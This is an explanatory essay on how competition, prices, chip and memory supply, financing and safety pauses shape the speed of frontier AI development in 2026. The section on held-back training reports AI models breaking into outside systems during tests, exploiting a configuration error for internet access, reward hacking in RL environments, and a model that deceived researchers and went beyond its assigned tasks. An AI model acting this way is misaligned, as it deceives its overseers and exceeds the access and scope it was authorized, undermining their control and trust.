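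The companies in Loury's model commit their research money at the start. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) instead has them pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. Each company then spends more when it has more rivals, the opposite of Loury's result. A rival's early win ends a company's spending as well as its chance at the prize, so working at full speed is less risky than in Loury's model.

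AI developers have costs of both kinds. Anthropic can't cancel most of its big computing contracts, so they resemble Loury's advance payment. But it can move its chips between research and serving customers, so using them for research is closer to Lee and Wilde's running cost. Neither model clearly predicts whether another rival would make Anthropic spend more or less.

Both also leave out experience. Doraszelski (2003) points out that in models with a constant discovery rate, what a company learned in the past has no effect on what it does now. This means no company can fall behind in such a race. But in AI, a company that has already trained a strong model can use it to write code, generate training data and help train the next one.

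### Close rivals and distant ones

Once companies can get ahead or fall behind, their effort depends on the size of the gap. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same in a two-stage race, in which both companies step up their research when the follower catches up. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) tested the idea in a laboratory experiment that paired people at random in a series of races. Average effort was highest when the two players were level.

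*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* concludes that even a follower whose chances are almost as good as the leader's will give up unless it has some way to jump ahead. The follower will expect the leader to respond to any challenge, so it would be spending money on a race it can't win. An AI company could jump ahead by, for example, finding a new training method, using a rival's published results or buying another company.

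*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models both how competition pushes close rivals to innovate and how it discourages companies that have fallen behind. Each industry has two companies, which are either level or one step apart. Level companies that compete fiercely earn little, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. But fierce competition also reduces the profit from catching up, so a company that is behind tries less hard. When competition is weak, companies are level most of the time, so more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already intense, one company soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to catch up, so more competition slows innovation. Innovation therefore rises with competition and then falls, forming an inverted U on a graph.

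Aghion and colleagues found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, using data on 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those cited often by later patents, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation might also affect competition, so they looked at policy changes imposed on particular industries, such as privatisation, and found a similar curve. It peaked near the median industry, where profit after the cost of capital was about 5% of sales.

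AI developers are hard to place on this curve. OpenAI's operating loss was larger than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so by the same measure its market would be more than perfectly competitive. But a company can lose that much by investing in future products, even if its rivals are weak. The model also assumes that a leader stops innovating because, if it advanced, its follower would automatically copy its previous technology. The leading AI developers have clearly kept innovating. The part of the theory that applies best to them is the effect of having closely matched rivals. Industries with evenly matched companies produced more patents at every level of competition.

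### Racing and caution

A company can also get ahead by taking less care over safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team's enmity $e$ ranges from 0, when it doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

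If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each of the $n$ teams chooses:

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With $\mu$ and $e$ both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five. More information makes matters worse. If two teams with full enmity know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak or has a close rival has more reason to cut corners.

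The model doesn't include time, so it predicts who wins and how carefully, but not when. Racing would make the first system arrive sooner only if safety work takes time or computing power that could have gone into capability. Customers can also add to the pressure. Mint reports that some Claude users objected to the restrictions Anthropic put on Fable 5 at its June 2026 release, which gave a less cautious rival a chance to attract them.

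*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates that three racing developers would pass through the takeoff period, its term for the most dangerous stretch of AI development, in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The contest to be first accounts for most of the difference in how readily developers press ahead. The model sets the strength of that contest, which has not been measured, at whatever level makes racing developers put half their computing power into research. The 18-month figure therefore depends heavily on whether that setting is right. The 69-month figure leaves the contest out, but it is also only a calculation, because nobody has observed these companies working under a common rule.

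### How rivals reacted to Claude Code

Companies moved to Anthropic's Claude Code in large numbers between late 2025 and early 2026, often from GitHub Copilot and Cursor, according to The Information. In response, OpenAI decided to close Sora, its video-generation app, and move the chips to coding and business products. Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* puts Sora's cost at $15 million a day. That is about $5.5 billion a year, or 11% of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. The closure shifted computing power from video to coding without changing the total, so competition can speed up progress in one subject by slowing it in another.

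OpenAI caught up soon afterwards. Codex grew from about 1 million weekly users in March 2026 to 4 million in April, and GPT-5.5 regained the top places on coding benchmarks. The chips from Sora probably came too late to contribute much to GPT-5.5, but they could have helped OpenAI serve the new users straight away.

Google was also behind. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted on a podcast in the spring that it slightly trailed its rivals in agentic coding, where a model uses tools to work through a long task largely on its own. According to 許, a journalist writing for a Taiwanese financial news site, Google responded by releasing a new version of Antigravity, which coordinates several AI agents. It also raised developers' usage limits and offered them a $100-a-month plan. By October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the ECI. The economic models in which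 followers become discouraged would have predicted less effort from Google, but it had the money to keep trying.

Microsoft resembles Arrow's monopolist. It led the market early with Copilot, and it earns much of its cash from Office, which companies pay for by the user. Agents that fill in spreadsheets and write reports could make many of those subscriptions unnecessary, so Microsoft had less reason to build them before rivals threatened it. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) points out that Microsoft also rents computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most likely to take Office customers away. Microsoft told investors that it gave new chips to its own products and researchers first, and the remainder to cloud customers. 許 reports that by June Microsoft was planning a cheaper coding model of its own for Copilot.

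Meta has kept spending even though its models are further behind. It released Muse Spark in April 2026 and Muse Glimmer, which anyone can download, in August. An updated Muse Spark was about eight points below the leader on the ECI that summer, a gap of roughly seven months at the recent pace of progress. Meta's advertising business pays for much of its capital expenditure, so it can keep spending before an AI product succeeds.

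In May 2026, SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, as a company might if it had given up hope of leading with its own models. Yet that month it also obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor then had about 300 employees, and its annualised revenue had grown from $4 million to $2 billion in 18 months. Buying Cursor was a way to gain a large group of paying programmers at once, which SpaceX could not have done by training a better version of Grok.

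In August, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Cursor's users would have fewer models to choose from, and SpaceX would have more reason to train a strong coding model to replace OpenAI's. The purchase itself paid for very little research, because the $60 billion price went to Cursor's owners. That sum is more than OpenAI's whole compute budget for 2026, which pays for training and experiments.

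### How often the lead changes hands

The lead on the ECI changed twice between early August and mid-November 2026. In August, Anthropic's Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, well within the margin of error. OpenAI took the lead in September with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic regained it on 9 November with Fable 5.2.

Frequent changes of leader are evidence that two companies are close, but not that either is speeding up. Suppose two companies always have equally good internal models, and each releases a new one every four months, two months after the other. If both improve at a steady 14 ECI points a year, each new model will beat the other company's latest by about 2.3 points, and the lead will change six times a year.

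Computing capacity also affects which company customers prefer. Asplund describes a cycle in which a new model attracts so many users that its developer runs short of computing power. The service slows down, the developer tightens its usage limits, and programmers move to a rival. Switching is often easy. 許 reports that the database company MongoDB uses three AI coding tools and buys them a year at a time so that it can change suppliers. But The Information found that many companies had stayed with Claude Code despite higher bills and better alternatives. Being first is therefore worth more than a few weeks of extra sales, but much less than the whole market, which the winner takes in Loury's model.

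### How quickly rivals copy

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a leader can charge for an advantage. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five points below Fable 5 on the ECI. If progress is 14 points a year, that is a lag of four and a half months, though Epoch's error ranges allow anything from no lag to about nine months. Semafor's *AI price war begins* also puts the leading American developers months ahead of their open rivals. The lag depends on when it is measured. Fable 5.2 scored almost 17 points more than Kimi K3, which is more than a year's progress, and a newer open model would have to close that gap.

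DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known example of fast copying. It appeared in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and scored three points lower than o1 on the ECI. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at about $294,000, on top of roughly $5.6 million for the final run of DeepSeek-V3, the general model on which R1 was built. These figures leave out the cost of earlier experiments, though many people took them for the full cost of a leading model. If final runs took up the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek spent about $26 million to $61 million on research compute, which is still very little by American standards.

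OpenAI kept most of its method for o1 secret, but this gave it a lead of only a few months. Google released its own reasoning model before R1. Its researchers must either have worked out the method from the little OpenAI had published or have already been pursuing the same idea. Either way, companies paid more than once for much the same discovery, as the duplicating developers do in the worked example. Nobody outside these companies knows whether more or less than two thirds of their work overlaps.

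Economists' models differ on whether easier copying would speed up progress. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, industries where followers can copy more easily reach a higher peak of innovation, because followers keep catching up and companies try hardest when they are level with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that if every developer published its findings at once, all of them would slow to the pace they would choose jointly, because nobody could win a lead. Much of the disagreement comes down to how long copying takes. A leader that expects several months of extra sales before it is copied still has a reason to invest, and its followers then have less to rediscover for themselves. Open-weight developers in 2026 were roughly that far behind the leaders, which suggests that copying was not yet fast enough to remove the reward for going first.

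### Earlier release or faster discovery?

Competition can shorten the delay between developing a capability and releasing it to customers without making anyone discover anything sooner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes such a delay in its model of competing AI companies, in which a new capability earns money and becomes visible to rivals only after some time has passed. O'Laughlin and colleagues report that four Anthropic engineers built Cowork, a version of Claude Code for office work, in ten days, with Claude writing most of the code. Cowork reached customers quickly, but it used abilities that Claude already had.

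Suppose a developer's research improves by 14 ECI points a year, and it normally holds each model for six months before release. When a rival appears, the developer cuts that delay to two months over the next year. Its public scores rise by almost 19 points that year, because customers receive 16 months of research in 12. If the delay then stays at two months, scores rise by 14 points the following year, so a forecast based on the faster year would be too high.

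Earlier release alone can't explain the faster progress since 2024. The yearly rise in the best ECI score almost doubled. If research had continued at the old pace, each year's releases would have had to contain almost two years of research. The delay between finishing a model and releasing it would then have had to shrink by more than ten months every year. Over two years, that adds up to 21 months, and no developer is known to have held back finished models for that long.

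A shorter delay before release could still account for some of the quick succession of models in 2026, including the one or two months between versions of Claude Fable. METR's study avoids this problem because it measured the capability of unreleased models at Anthropic, but it doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from rivalry.

### The price war

By the summer of 2026, competition had extended to prices. Entrepreneur's *A Price War Is Brewing Between OpenAI and Anthropic*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in June OpenAI was considering large price cuts in response to Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that the cost of AI was a serious problem for business customers, and Uber had already used up its AI budget for the year. The table draws mainly on the timeline in Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Prices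 are per million tokens, first for what the model reads and then for what it writes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI announces its small model GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 and $6 |
| 30 June | Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10, as a temporary offer |
| 24 July | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 at $5 and $25, about half the price of Fable 5 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts Luna by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20 |
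| 10 August | Anthropic drops its plan to raise the price of Sonnet 5 |
| 22 September | Both companies release cheaper versions of their best models |

Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) reports that the September releases came within hours of each other. Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, a Swedish article based on the Financial Times, reports that by August customers' costs for leading American models had fallen by nearly a quarter since mid-July.

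Competition from Chinese developers caused part of the price cutting. Semafor puts Fable's price per token at about 50 times that of DeepSeek's V4, and some customers had saved up to 95% by using expensive models only for difficult work. DoorDash and Airbnb had begun to use Chinese models. Woolf notes that without its 80% price cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost. However, prices per token can exaggerate the difference, because a cheap model may need more tokens or attempts. At its highest setting, Luna performed about as well as DeepSeek's V4 Flash and cost just under twice as much per task.

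Better methods lower prices too, but usually more slowly than this. Even if the price of a given level of performance fell tenfold a year, the fastest rate Gundlach and colleagues found, it would drop only about 19% in the 34 days between Luna's announcement and its price cut. OpenAI more likely gave up much of its profit on each sale than found an unusually large saving in how it runs Luna.

A price cut reduces profit by a larger proportion than it reduces the price. OpenAI charged $1.60 before the cut, and $0.32 after it, for a job in which Luna reads a million tokens and writes 100,000. If the computing costs OpenAI $0.20, an invented figure, the profit falls from $1.40 to $0.12, and OpenAI has to sell almost 12 times as many jobs to have the same amount left for research.

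*Power Couple?* (2026) shows how competition can weaken the incentive to improve an AI model. When two developers compete in the paper's economic model, extra capability can bring each of them less additional revenue than it would bring a monopolist, and that revenue grows more slowly as both expand. If the potential market is large enough, though, each developer still bases its decision mostly on expected sales. Developers that think AI could eventually do much of the world's office work will therefore keep investing even when today's margins are thin.

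Low prices put less pressure on companies with other businesses. A Forrester analyst quoted by 許 calls coding tools an entry product, which big technology companies can sell cheaply because programmers who use them go on to buy cloud computing and storage. Google and Microsoft can recover the money from those sales, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on income from their models. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) adds that in October OpenAI and Anthropic needed to show investors a sustainable business ahead of planned share sales, which limited how far they could cut prices.

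The price war had not visibly reduced Anthropic's spending by the end of September. Its computing bill kept rising in the third quarter, even though price cuts slowed its revenue growth. Anthropic books most of its capacity far ahead, so if thinner margins led it to cut back that autumn, the effect would mainly show in late 2027 and 2028.

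## What could slow progress while spending rises?

A developer that doubles its computing budget gets less than twice the computing power if chip rental prices rise. Suppose it rented 100,000 chips last year for $2 billion, or $20,000 each. This year it has $4 billion, but renting the same chip costs 40% more, or $28,000. It can rent about 143,000 chips, so its capacity grows by only 43%. Doubling its capacity would take $5.6 billion.

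According to Dwarkesh, the price of chips rented at short notice has risen 40% since February. A developer with long contracts at fixed prices would avoid most of this increase until the contracts ran out.

The loss of capability may be modest. In recent years, a tenfold rise in effective compute went with a gain of about 13 points on the ECI, or 21 points if all the gains are attributed to physical compute. At those rates, a 40% price rise would reduce capability by 1.9 to 3.1 points, or seven to eleven weeks of progress at the recent pace. These estimates are rough because compute may not have caused all of those gains. If prices rose 40% every year, the loss would recur every year.

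### Memory, processors and power

Memory chips are in especially short supply. An AI processor can calculate only as fast as memory supplies it with data, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and laptops. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) describes the shortage of AI processors as fundamentally a memory problem and explains that HBM competes with other DRAM for the same silicon wafers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90% of the world's DRAM.

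Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* (2026), a Turkish article, reports that the contract price of one common memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. If memory bought at contract prices had made up a hypothetical 9% of an AI server's cost, a 5.5-fold price rise would make the server about 41% more expensive, assuming its other costs stayed the same.

AI developers can pay more for memory chips, but they can't quickly increase the supply. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* cites a forecast that the industry's capacity to make DRAM will grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028. AI data centres already use roughly 70% of the world's supply. If output grows in line with capacity and AI data centres buy every chip made in 2028, they will get about 2.1 times as much memory as in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity recently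 grew 2.6-fold in a single year. That growth will have to slow unless engineers get more computing out of each unit of memory.

The outlook for HBM alone is a little better. A Samsung executive said it could make up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026. If total production also grows by about 22% that year, HBM output would be about 1.8 times its 2026 level.

*Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) quotes the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, warning that in 2027 "even money can't buy goods". He expects supply to catch up with demand in late 2028 at the earliest. Memory sellers gain when customers hurry to order, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. Their order books are better evidence, and SK Hynix has already sold its DRAM and HBM through 2029. One rich developer can still outbid a phone maker or a rival, but when all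 the developers bid for the same chips, much of the extra money raises the price.

Developers also pay for some memory long before they receive it. Suppliers now want contracts of up to five years and ask customers to prepay 25% to 30%. A developer that orders $10 billion of memory for 2028 could therefore spend $3 billion immediately and gain no computing power from it for over a year. Memory makers have reason to want such guarantees, because shortages in their industry have often ended in gluts. Howell (2026) notes in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that this shortage could also lead to overcapacity. A glut would let developers buy more memory for less money.

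Electric power takes time to arrange as well. In August 2026 OpenAI joined a data-centre project in Ohio of about 8 gigawatts, roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors. The project will pay for its own energy and infrastructure, so part of the investment will go into equipment that does no computing. If a developer expects to use $10 billion of chips for five years, but they sit idle for six months waiting for a grid connection, it loses a tenth of their working life, worth $1 billion. Local opposition could cause more delays. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) says that AI arguably helped Democrats sceptical of data centres make large gains in the US midterm elections.

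### Investors and lenders

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. According to The Korea Times, investors worried that returns might not justify the spending and the growing debt used to fund it. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, also mentions weaker demand. When a company's share price falls, it keeps the money from shares it has already sold, but it will raise less from selling the same number again.

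Despite these doubts, Anthropic sold shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. It expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and it raised another $26 billion privately. Together, these sums are about one and a half times the computing commitments due within 12 months. The private investors included Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and Micron, which supply chips or computing power to the AI industry. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence of confidence than the same sum from investors that don't supply the industry.

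Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading, while US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By around the start of December, the company's value had fallen to about $1.4 trillion, compared with $1.5 trillion at the offer price, according to World Journal's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, a Chinese-language article relaying the Financial Times.

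OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027. It had hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. World Journal reports that it was struggling to raise even that and had given investors more time. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion below plan, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026). Safety may be a sincere reason for the delay, but these figures would have made a listing difficult anyway.

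World Journal puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at about $13.5 billion including share-based pay, more than the $10.9 billion that PYMNTS reported. At the higher rate, $20 billion would cover about 4.4 months of losses, though share-based pay uses no cash. A disappointing round makes a budget that triples every year harder to finance, but it doesn't mean OpenAI is about to run out of money, since the company raised $122 billion earlier in the year.

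Borrowing is the main alternative, but it is expensive for OpenAI because no major agency has rated its debt. Suppose a developer can afford to repay $2.37 billion a year for five years. At 6% interest it can borrow $10 billion for chips, but at 12% it can borrow only about $8.6 billion, which buys 14% fewer chips. Both rates are invented, but the example suggests that even doubling the interest rate would hurt less than lenders refusing to lend at all. Either problem would reduce computing power only after the usual delay between booking capacity and using it.

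### Training that developers held back

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their own work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and in September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Anthropic's models had also entered outside systems during tests. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

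| What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | Training resumed under tighter controls |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted it but still held back some smaller runs |
| OpenAI's work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August, with different end dates | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September |
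| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks in the summer | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November |
| OpenAI's RL on its best models and its internal use of them | 11 days in September | Both resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Permanently | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Anthropic announced its pause in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies partly blamed their RL environments, which can encourage reward hacking. A developer that withdraws such environments can keep training in other environments, and may end up with a better model after repairing the faulty ones.

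OpenAI's two full pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all its progress had stopped for that time, it would have lost about one ECI point, which is less than Epoch AI's revision of Astra's score. Outsiders therefore couldn't detect the pauses in the index even if they had stopped progress completely.

After the July incident, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, and its RL compute fell sharply. The restrictions of 7 August instead mostly moved computing power to other models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the number of processors assigned to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that out of every 100 processors, about 25 had been working on Astra-class models and 75 on others. A week later the numbers were about 10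 and 87, so the total had fallen by only about 2%. The comparison covers one week and doesn't measure how useful the other work was, but it shows that a limit on one model may reduce a developer's total training only slightly.

The new safeguards could slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, and RL requires a lot of inference. In the example of the doubled budget, capacity grew 1.43 times. If half of that capacity went to inference that needed monitoring, the useful gain would be about 1.3 times. A two-week pause takes up 4% of one year, while monitoring uses compute for as long as it continues. Monitoring methods that need less compute could reduce this overhead.

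OpenAI has also blocked internet access for models in training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes. More such discoveries could lead to more pauses.

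OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra delayed a product as well as research. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Customers got a new Astra two to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October the dropped model would have been released. The new model may also be better than the one OpenAI dropped, so the length of the delay doesn't directly measure lost capability.

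### Would one developer's pause slow the field?

When two developers are almost level, a pause by one has little effect on the best model available. If one developer in the earlier example of alternating releases skips a turn, customers wait an extra two months for the next advance, worth about 2.3 ECI points. The rival's next model then brings the field back to its old trend. The effect would be larger if the paused company had been far ahead, or if its rival had relied on it for ideas.

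In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's and Anthropic's release schedules might diverge as a result. Yet OpenAI took the lead on the ECI with Astra a few weeks later, and Anthropic's next record, in November, was above the earlier trend. The summer's restrictions evidently didn't stop the field from advancing, though their full effect might appear only in later models.

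Amodei asked for a much longer delay in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. Moran quotes his view that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. At the recent pace, a delay that long would mean giving up 14 to 28 ECI points, compared with the one point that OpenAI might have lost through its pauses. More than one company would also have to slow down. In August the best open-weight model was about four and a half months behind Anthropic's, so if Anthropic alone had paused, that model's developer might have caught up well before a year was over.

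*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (ANI, 2026) reports that the essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can find problems that justify a pause, but their presence alone doesn't slow progress.

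The White House accord of 29 September has the same limitation, because a company could meet all its terms and still train models as fast as before. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

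Trump rejects a slowdown and vowed that day never to "stifle" AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can hold back a dangerous model without stopping everyone else's safe ones. The argument's weakness is that each company decides for itself what counts as safe while under commercial pressure.

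Opponents can also argue that a slowdown would delay benefits. Amodei has often cited his father's death from a disease that later became curable as a reason to take such delays seriously. The harm from a delay would depend on how much AI speeds up medicine and whether models a year or two older could do much of the same work.

A pause may also delay progress by less than its full length if companies keep building. OpenAI joined the Ohio project in the same month it announced its first training pause. If a developer's computing power triples every year, it has about 1.7 times as much after a six-month pause. It could use the extra chips to make up some of the lost progress, but not all of it, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Progress could therefore be unusually fast for a period after a pause if construction continues during it.

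On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, whatever the business or political pressure. Anthropic will still owe most of its computing bills during any pause, so keeping that promise could mean paying for chips that bring in less revenue.

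## Can investment be read as a forecast?

Anthropic has signed contracts worth $895 billion, some of which run into the 2040s. Many people treat commitments of this size as a forecast, arguing that a well-informed company would not make them unless it expected its models to improve very quickly. The argument assumes that AI developers know more than outsiders, spend according to what they believe, and have judged well in the past.

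Developers know more than outsiders about the near future because they test models months before releasing them. METR, for example, needed Anthropic's unpublished scores to find that the company's progress had sped up. But most of the contracts pay for capacity in later years, and developers can learn much less about those years from unreleased models. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's research institute, models modest, substantial and extreme outcomes for 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. The scenarios are illustrations, not the expectations of Anthropic's managers, but economists writing for a leading developer still thought a small effect worth modelling.

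A company's budget is also an imperfect measure of what its leaders expect. Anthropic's spending may understate Amodei's optimism, because he fears bankruptcy if growth comes a year late. Other companies may spend more than their expectations alone would justify, for reasons such as fear of a rival.

The industry's record of past judgements is mixed. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By Anthropic's own count, Claude's share of the company's code passed 90% only in September 2026, a year after the end of that period. But Anthropic also underestimated demand for the third quarter of 2026, and so bought too little computing power. Meta has lost more than $60 billion since 2020 on virtual and augmented reality, a market that has stayed small. Judging the industry only by today's leading developers would overrate its judgement, because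 companies that bet badly have dropped out.

### How confident does a company have to be?

Suppose a company can spend $100 billion for a chance at a business worth $2 trillion. If it cares only about the average outcome, the bet pays when the chance of success is above 5%, because 5% of $2 trillion is $100 billion. If staying out would also cost it $50 billion of existing business, 2.5% is enough. With a cost of $C$, a prize worth $V$ and a loss of $L$ from not spending, the chance $p$ has to satisfy:

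$$p > \frac{C - L}{V}$$

The threshold changes again if the company can recover some of its money, or if failure would cost it more than the $100 billion. All the amounts in the table are invented.

| Situation | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Spend $100 billion for a $2 trillion prize | 5% |
| Staying out would also lose $50 billion of business | 2.5% |
| As in the row above, but after a failure the company could sell or rent out its chips for $40 billion | 0.5% |
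| Staying out would lose $50 billion, but failure would destroy another $300 billion of the company's value | 15% |

A rich company with other uses for its data centres can spend $100 billion on an outcome it considers very unlikely. A company that depends on one product and can't cancel its contracts needs to be more confident before spending that much. On this reasoning, a $100 billion investment by Anthropic is stronger evidence of belief in the outcome than the same investment by Google.

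The example also leaves out when the prize arrives. If investors want a return of 12% a year, $2 trillion in two years' time is worth about $1.6 trillion today, and $2 trillion in ten years' time about $640 billion. To break even, the bet then needs about a 6% chance of success if the prize would arrive in two years, or 16% if it would arrive in ten. Someone who sees only the $100 billion can't tell whether the company sees a small chance of fast progress or a larger chance of slow progress.

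*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) formally derives a forecast from the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. That spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion for 2026, and the paper projects $1.09 trillion for 2027. It assumes that the last dollar invested at least breaks even, then calculates how much more productive the AI sector must have become to justify the spending. The result is a factor of about 2.7, which would add around 5 percentage points to US output by 2030. That is far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024, when he predicted that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

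Wachter and Wachter's higher scenarios, with up to 58 points of extra growth, depend on further jumps in productivity after the present one. They set the chance of another jump at 50% a year for two years. They chose that figure to represent maximum uncertainty and to match the spread of industry forecasts, so the spending data can't confirm it.

Their own model shows why. Let $p$ be the chance of a jump, $e^{\xi}$ its size and $\alpha$ the share of output that goes to capital. The prospect of a jump multiplies the amount of capital a company should own by:

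$$\left[(1-p) + p\,e^{(1-\alpha)\xi}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ is one third, a 50% chance of a 2.7-fold jump in productivity justifies owning 78% more capital. So does a 13% chance of a tenfold jump, or a certain gain of 78%. A company that expects solid improvement would therefore build the same data centres as one gambling on an upheaval.

### Other reasons to spend

The $50 billion in the example represents the fear of being left behind. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) argues that this fear keeps companies spending even when returns are uncertain, and cites a projection that Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, would fall by about 90% in 2026. Fear can also make the industry look more confident than any company in it. Four companies that each see a 2.5% chance of winning would together spend $400 billion, even though, if only one can win,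 their estimates add up to a 10% chance that any of them does.

Some of the money comes from suppliers, who have their own reasons to invest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) reports that Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and may add $15 billion, while Google has put in about $23 billion and may add $20 billion. Anthropic has promised to buy computing power from both. If a supplier invests $20 billion in a developer and then sells it $100 billion of computing power at a 30% profit margin, the supplier earns $30 billion on the sales. It would still gain $10 billion overall if its shares in the developer became worthless.

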